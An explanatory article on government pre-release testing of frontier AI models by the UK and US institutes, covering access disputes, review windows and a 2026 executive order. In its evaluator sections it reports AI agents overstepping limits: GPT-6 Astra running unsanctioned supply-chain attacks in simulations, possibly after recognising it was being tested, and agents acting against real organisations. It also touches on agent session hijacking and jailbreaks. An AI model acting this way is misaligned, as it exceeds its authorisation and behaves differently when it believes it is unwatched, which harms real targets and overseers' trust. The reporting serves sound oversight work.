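# Government testing of AI models before release: disputes over access, timing and burden

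## How governments test AI models before release

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model by someone outside the company that built it, before its release to customers or the public. Governments began doing this in late 2023. The two main public bodies involved are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that has changed its name twice and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Both focus on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Both also depend on voluntary agreements, under which a company gives a government access without being legally required to. Each new model can therefore reopen terms that seemed settled with the last one.

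### From training to general release

A company does most of the work on a model long before the public hears of it. It first trains a neural network on a very large body of text, code and other data, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. In further rounds, the company trains the network to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse dangerous requests. Along the way, it saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that testers could evaluate, but the results may not hold for the released version, because later training changes what the model can do.

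A government tester could in principle start this early. An embedded evaluator, an outside tester with continuing access inside the company, would see checkpoints as they appear. The US government has announced no such arrangement in its agreements with companies. It has said publicly that the agreements give access before release, but not how long before.

When a version looks close to final, the company runs its own safety tests, usually against thresholds it has set. For example, a threshold might be a level of help with biological weapons at which the company would not release the model without extra protection. The company also finishes the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Outside testers, including contractors, academic groups and the government institutes, tend to start work at about this stage.

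A government that wants to test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards has to ask for two versions of the model. To find out whether the model can plan a cyber attack, testers need a version that will not refuse. They test the safeguards on the version that customers will get.

Some companies then let trusted partners use the model before general release, often to find and repair flaws in software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reserved its Mythos models, which specialise in cybersecurity, for partners in its Project Glasswing programme. According to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, it built a separate model, Fable 5, to bring many of the same capabilities to the public. Partner access makes the phrase "before release" ambiguous, because a government may test a model before the public gets it while outside firms are already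 using it.

General release comes last, but testing can continue afterward. Customers find uses that no tester thought of, and companies change safeguards on models already in service. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can be downloaded, a government can test it without the developer's agreement, which it needs only for testing before release.

### The UK institute

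Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It took over from a government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper for Parliament, ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". They wrote that most evaluations of advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. They added that only governments can run national security tests, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

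Ministers listed four areas for the first tests. Tests of dual-use capabilities would assess how much a model helps someone commit cyber crime, work with dangerous biology or chemistry, or acquire weapons. Tests of societal impacts would cover bias, privacy and effects on democratic institutions. For system safety and security, testers would attack a whole system, or examine one safeguard at a time, to learn how it fails. The fourth area was loss of control, which later government statements tend to call autonomy. Testers would check whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene.

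According to the same paper, AISI "is not a regulator" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It also would not designate any system as safe, partly because evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do. AISI can tell a company that a safeguard fails, but it cannot make the company fix it or hold back the launch.

In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Other programmes in his department took over bias and freedom of speech, which had been a good part of the institute's work on societal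 impacts. Loss of control remained a concern, and Kyle wrote that risks might one day come "from the models themselves". He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

AISI gained no new powers with its new name. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked the government to assess how compulsory pre-deployment testing would affect public safety. The minister's reply, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's work before and after deployment as a "voluntary collaboration" that had covered over 30 models since November 2023. It did not address compulsory testing. On the same day Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a question about giving the institute binding regulatory functions. She announced none and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

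### The US centre

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate products.

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but he kept the testing. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits autonomy, although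 the department also asked for studies of backdoors and covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. It also told CAISI to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments, a job AISI has never had.

As of May 2026 the centre had no permanent legal standing, and Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Because an administration can create such a body by its own decision, it can also rename or move it the same way. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence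 (CAISSI).

The centre's place in government also changed. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by the technology publication The Information, reported in October that the White House was planning to put three of the centre's senior officials under the president's science adviser and his national cyber director. By November staff were reporting informally to a White House office, and an Associated Press story published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) raised the question of the centre's independence.

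CAISSI, like AISI, cannot block a release, but the US government as a whole has stronger tools. In mid-June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone to comply, Engadget reported. That order did not rest on any testing agreement, but when a company gives CAISSI a model, the government has other ways to act on what it learns.

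### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

Arguments about access often refer to two international texts, both less binding than their reputation suggests. The first, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), dates from 2 November 2023, the closing day of the Bletchley summit. It is a chair's statement, the host's record of what participants in the session on testing acknowledged. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the session, along with companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

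The participants agreed that new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", but that sentence does not specify who must assess them. They said developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". Governments have a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", but only for models "developed within their countries". The text does not contain the word "access", and it gives no dates, number of days or description of what a company would hand over.

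Sunak described the outcome in stronger terms in the UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. He said governments and companies had reached a historic agreement to test models together before and after release, so that companies would no longer "mark their own homework". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* follows this stronger version, reporting that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for pre-deployment testing. It cites a Politico report of April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so for AISI. Whether those three broke a promise depends partly on which of that day's two documents is taken as the promise.

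The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 are more detailed. The first sixteen signatories included companies outside the United States, such as Mistral AI in France, Samsung Electronics and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu.ai in China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

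*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, gives companies discretion over outside testing. Companies will assess risks before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". They should consider the results of external evaluations, such as those by their home governments, "as appropriate". They will also explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models. Under a strict reading, a company could meet that last commitment by publishing a statement that no government takes part.

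The signatories defined "home governments" as those of the countries where companies have their headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, that is the United States. The Bletchley statement similarly refers to models developed within a government's own country, although it adds that this does not limit the responsibilities of governments where a model is deployed. Little in either text therefore entitles AISI, the British institute, to access frontier models, which mostly come from other countries.

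### The American agreements

The US agreements come closer to a promise of access. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement did not define a "major" model or state how long before release the access would begin. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

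On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their own agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's statement eleven months earlier had mentioned only unclassified work.

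Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company signed the agreement because well-constructed tests show whether its systems work as intended and help it keep ahead of cyber attacks and other criminal misuse. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

Meta had not signed an agreement by May, although the press reported that month that every major American developer was taking part. Meta had launched its latest model, Muse Spark, in April, and by June the government was emailing the company to ask for its models, according to an Engadget report on a New York Times story. A Meta spokesperson said that the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. It is unclear whether it has since signed. In early August the White House invited Meta, Anthropic,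 OpenAI and Google to discuss a new set of voluntary tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

Those tests concern hacking ability and came out of an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Unlike the earlier texts, the order gave a figure for the review window, the period in which a government can test a model before the company releases it further. It aimed for companies to give the authorities up to 30 days. That figure is a maximum with no minimum, so a company that allowed three days would be within it. The administration finalised the framework in August, but as of September the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the companies have agreed to do.

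### The four matters in dispute

The most basic dispute is over whether a government gets access to a given model. It intensified in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not receive the two companies' new models. Governments and companies also disagree about whether access should begin during training, before trusted partners get the model, or only in the last days before general release. They disagree about whether testers should get only the product that customers will see, a copy without safeguards, or something more. The remaining dispute is over who should bear the cost. At Bletchley, governments said they planned to invest in their own testing capacity, but neither the summit texts nor the American announcements settle who pays for company engineers' time or for a delayed launch.

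## The evaluators' case for early access

Supporters of government testing, including AISI and British ministers, have five main reasons for wanting to see a model before its release. Some releases are irreversible, especially when a company publishes a model's weights. Governments know things about weapons and attacks that companies do not. A company that tests its own product has a commercial interest in the result. Governments need time to protect their systems from what a new model makes possible. And developers can fix flaws that testers find early. All five reasons support outside testing, but giving governments every model on launch day would address some of them almost as well.

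### Releases that nobody can undo

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Nor can it rely on the model's safeguards, because people who download the model can train it further, which may remove them. In October 2026, AISI reported that one safeguard for open-weight protein models, filtering the data before training, worked but might not survive further training by someone else.

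For these models a test on launch day comes too late. By the time testers find a dangerous capability, strangers have the file.

The argument is weaker for models that stay on the company's own servers. Anthropic showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once when it shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Withdrawal can't undo harm that users have already caused, so early testing still has value, but only for preventing harm between the launch and the discovery of the problem.

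Most of the companies known to have testing agreements keep the weights of their best models private, so the agreements largely miss open-weight releases, for which early access matters most. Testing hosted models still helps indirectly. In July 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's tests of a hosted model therefore provide a rough forecast of what anyone may be able to download within the year. If AISI received the hosted model only on launch day, it would lose perhaps a few weeks of that warning.

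### Knowledge of weapons and attacks

AISI's founding paper claims that only governments can run national security tests. This claim is easiest to defend for chemical and biological weapons, where a tester has to know which information would really help someone build a weapon. A government that gave companies a list of that information would be spreading the knowledge it wants to contain.

Governments' secret information is mainly a reason for them to do the testing, since they can still use it on launch day. It is a reason to test before release only if government testers are the only people able to recognise a particular danger. In that case, a model released before they see it reaches the public without any check for that danger.

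Private testers can do a good deal of cybersecurity testing without state secrets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a private evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Astra's success rate on the easiest group of tasks was 63%, against 14% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI built its hardest cyber test with an American security company, SpecterOps, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much secret knowledge adds to testing in biology or chemistry, because a government is unlikely to publish the tests that depend on it.

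### Companies as judges of their own products

In the founding paper, the UK government complained that companies' own safety research follows "no common standard in quality or consistency", and it wanted governments to provide evaluations free of commercial pressure. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, illustrate why, because AISI and OpenAI described the model differently.

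Both wanted to know whether Astra stays within the limits of its assigned task. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never did.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave it difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Other language models generated the response to every action, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The environment had an internet connection that looked like an oversight, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, so Astra had an opportunity and a reason to look for a solution elsewhere. The testers also switched off the filters that normally block attacks, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*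 (2026).

Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests. The misbehavior included supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

AISI's own post, published on 28 September, compared Astra with earlier models. Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The 29.2% and the 60 of 499 (12%) must be based on different runs or outcomes, so they do not show a change over time.

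Astra looked better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's, and both results could be right. The drop from 60 runs to 2 suggests that Astra mostly respects a limit when someone states it clearly but is much less reliable when the limit is only implied. A customer would want to know that, and would not learn it from OpenAI's comparison alone.

AISI's result is in doubt mainly because Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. Astra frequently mentioned the possibility in its written reasoning and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulated environment. If it attacked only when it had recognised that the target was fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act on the real internet. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. It pointed out that, in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly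 described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits. AISI also looked for attempts by Astra to sabotage AI safety research and found none.

AISI could have run the same test on launch day, but early access allowed its findings to be published when the model was released. OpenAI included them in that day's system card, although Socket complained that the launch announcement omitted them. Private evaluators can also provide independent tests. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra over three days, and OpenAI published its results in the same document. Apollo cautioned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was so short and the model was so often aware of being tested. A public institute may find it easier than a small private firm to publish bad news about a large company, but AISI, like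 a private firm, needs that company's consent to test its next model.

### Time to prepare defences

The founding paper presented evaluations as a possible "early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". This argument depends on early access, because a warning that comes only when the model is released gives defenders no time to prepare. AISI's cyber tests provide the most detailed public evidence of what such warnings contain.

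AISI runs many of these tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

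AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could partly be luck, but the first completion of Cooling Tower also suggests that the model had improved.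 A government that had tested Mythos Preview only once, in April, would have underestimated the version available a month later, so repeated access looks more useful for this purpose than a single early test.

AISI has also had trouble keeping up with the general pace of AI progress. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, but that this might be a single jump.

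Another surprise came in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI had spent five months building, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and Sol in none, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, which affects how much testing fits into a short review window.

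Some of AISI's choices made the test easier than a real attack. The testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no human team defended the network, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But a larger budget or a human directing the attack might improve the models' results, which AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

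Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, used the result to urge organisations to reassess their defences. He advised them to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported.

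The timing of this warning does not fit the argument for early access very well. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The prime minister saw the findings before AISI published them on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. Early access may have given the government a head start, but other organisations got the warning after the model was already available. Haigh also acknowledged that none of his advice was new. If the advice is much the same for every model, a few weeks' notice of one model's exact abilities changes little except how urgently people should follow it.

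Some people doubt that the danger is as great as such tests imply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays the point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because AISI tests them without some of the protections that public versions have. According to The Straits Times, AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department by December, but the newspaper did not connect them with any of the models that AISI had tested.

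### Repairs, and whether the tests led to any

Ministers also present early testing as a way to get products fixed. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the government worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". He was quoted in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release on AISI's first two years of results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

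According to the department, the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The safeguards were improving, however. AISI's testers had once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI's work with companies on their safeguards may explain some of the increase, but companies also strengthen safeguards for their own reasons, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

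A company can repair a hosted product even after launch, so this argument supports early access only to the extent that the flaw would do harm before it was fixed. The clearest public example of a government finding that helped a company fix a product comes from a test of a released product. In July 2025 CAISI, the American centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. A skilled attacker could have combined them with another kind of attack to control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack succeeded about half the time.

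OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent as one of several collaborations that led to real security improvements, through "rapid feedback loops to resolve related vulnerabilities". Others involved joint testing of safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI had received ChatGPT Agent early, which OpenAI says helped the team understand how the system worked. The team then attacked the version customers were already using, so in this case early access helped the testers prepare but did not get the flaws fixed before launch.

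The newer models have been tested a lot, but there is much less evidence that the testing led to changes. In the part of the Astra system card that covers AISI's findings, OpenAI names no changes it made in response, and it released the model the same day it published the findings. It attributes its stricter internal controls to the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to its own discovery that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which its rules require much stronger protection. *Path to Astra* also bases that classification on OpenAI's own investigation.

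AISI's April report on Mythos Preview advises organisations that might come under attack, but does not mention any change to the model or its safeguards. Anthropic had by then announced an initiative of over $100 million to secure critical software, because it considered the model so dangerous. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on high-risk cyber help than the version AISI had tested. In TRT Haber's account, OpenAI does not say AISI's results were the reason.

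Some findings have changed the tests. During a routine cyber evaluation in summer 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI described this as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" before companies widely deploy more capable models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved, and AISI later examined why it had pursued a supply chain attack. AISI designed its evaluation of Astra around recent cases of this kind. A discovery in a model already in use can therefore help testers examine the next one, and access on release day is enough for that purpose.

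The public record probably understates the influence of government testers. A company that quietly fixes a flaw before launch has little reason to disclose it, and AISI has to keep some of its findings confidential. The same lack of disclosure would also hide cases in which a company received a warning and did nothing. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing, some time after each release, the date they received each government finding and what they changed because of it.

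## The companies' case for short and voluntary testing

Most large American developers have agreed to let governments test their models, but they dispute how long testers should have and whether companies can keep refusing. The fullest evidence comes from May and June 2026, when President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on testing and signed a revised version twelve days later. Companies said little in public at the time, so most accounts of their objections rest on unnamed officials and industry staff. Lawyers and policy analysts have added other objections by working out what should worry a company.

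### The order that Trump cancelled, then signed

White House officials drafted the order after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give federal agencies access to their most capable models up to 90 days before public release, so the agencies could look for dangerous capabilities and prepare defences. On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and others on the plan, according to Reuters (2026), citing The Information. Cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks also sent representatives.

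Three unnamed people told Politico that industry officials wanted the window cut to 14 days (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relays a similar report from CNN. Neither article names a company that asked for 14 days. One of Politico's sources added that industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, which suggests they were not trying to keep the government out altogether.

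The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an order on the afternoon of 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

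Several accounts credit the reversal to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks seemed content when officials briefed him that week, but began to object on Wednesday night and called the president on Thursday morning without telling anyone. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. In September, Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* gave much the same account, also from unnamed people, and added that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had told others about the call.

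The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The Washington Post's *Silicon override* (2026) also relies on unnamed people, one of whom said the Musk and Zuckerberg calls took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement but before he told his staff that the order could not go ahead.

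Musk denied that he had talked Trump out of signing the order. He wrote that he still did not know what was in it and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterwards (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). These denials contradict the timing Axios reported but fit the Post's, under which the calls could have kept the order shelved without causing the postponement.

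News outlets reported other reasons for the delay. Four people told Politico that several chief executives could not come at such short notice, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send more junior people. One source told Axios that Trump simply "hates regulation".

According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which also relied on unnamed officials and others, Wiles quickly revived the order with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that it could not put off an order forever while their models grew more powerful. Officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by telephone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, approved the text that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

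BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the window from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials to consult. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had also secured the voluntary framework and, with an official at the National Economic Council, had pushed for the sentence ruling out licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and contained that sentence. If Sacks won those points, he did so before the cancelled signing, and the cancellation gained the industry little except a window 60 days shorter. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the immediate fight but lost the larger one.

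### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains the provisions on testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a way of deciding which models matter and a voluntary framework for developers.

Under paragraph (a), the agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". He must consult other officials, but the paragraph does not require him to consult companies. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes companies as having significant influence over which models are covered. The order supports that only in a weak sense,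 because developers help design the framework and can ask about their own models. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the criteria are secret, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them.

Under paragraph (b)(i) of the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. An early answer could help a company plan its launch. The developer starts this process, and the order does not require it to ask.

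Paragraph (b)(ii) counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although many news reports described them as the 30 days before public release. If a company gives a model to the government on 1 March, to partners on 31 March and to the public on 31 May, the government has it for three months before public release, but the company waits only 30 days to start using it with partners. The Post, which had seen the May draft, described the draft's 90 days as running up to public release, whereas BGR treated both the 90-day and 30-day windows as ending when partners get the model. If the Post was right, the signed order could give the government almost as much warning before a public launch as the draft would have done.

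The same paragraph makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders who might misuse or steal the model. It also mentions limits on use and disclosure, but it does not set out the terms of any of these protections or limits. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that wants a remedy for a breach of confidentiality has to find it in other law or negotiate it in its own agreement.

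Under paragraph (b)(iii) of the order, the government and the developer choose trusted partners together. A bank or software company would value being chosen. The order does not specify who decides if the government and the developer disagree about a partner.

Paragraph (c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but it restricts only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department did not need the June order when it directed Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later that month.

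Sacks read the order even more narrowly. He wrote on X that participants in the White House discussions had agreed it would cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not new version numbers of existing models. The White House also said on the day of the signing that it was not overseeing all new models. But section 3 provides for a threshold, not a step-change test, and once a company's models exceed a fixed threshold, minor updates to them normally will too. The order will stay as narrow as Sacks described only if the NSA keeps raising the threshold or agrees to ignore small improvements.

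### Time lost to rivals and to China

Companies and their allies objected most often to the lost time. A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months before a rival passes it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. A company that held back a finished model for 90 days could therefore launch it after newer models had come out, and under a voluntary scheme its rivals might not have waited at all. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accept that a 90-day window is "a real cost in a fast-moving race". Customers would also have to wait, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns of competitive consequences for businesses that depend on adopting new models early.

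White House officials replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. Sacks gave a stronger answer once the window had shrunk to 30 days. In a post quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), he wrote that the shorter period would let American companies comply "without delaying new model releases". He presumably assumed that the government can test while the company finishes its own checks. If that is right, companies had good reason to object to a 90-day wait because of lost time, but that objection is weak against the order as signed.

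A company that waits for testing falls behind its domestic rivals only if they do not wait too. One rule for everyone would remove most of that disadvantage, but it would have to be compulsory, or at least impossible for any large company to ignore, which companies may not like.

Sacks emphasized competition with China more. He told Trump that reviews could make the United States lose the AI race, according to a senior official who spoke to the Post. The American lead is short, only a few months on AISI's cyber tasks, and a full 90-day delay to every American release would use up much of it.

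But delaying a release need not delay research, because the developer can go on using the model internally and training the next one while officials test it. The delay does reduce revenue, customer feedback and the spread of American products abroad. These matter in a long contest with China, but less directly than Sacks implied in his warning. Some administration officials thought competition with China was a reason to test, because China could otherwise use newly released models to attack the United States before anyone had prepared.

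Sacks also argued that a review would prevent little. On his podcast in May, he said that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Within weeks, Anthropic announced that it would release Mythos to all its customers, Gold reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. A company can reverse its decision to hold a model back, and the government may want to have tested the model before that happens.

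### Secrets, leaks and lawsuits

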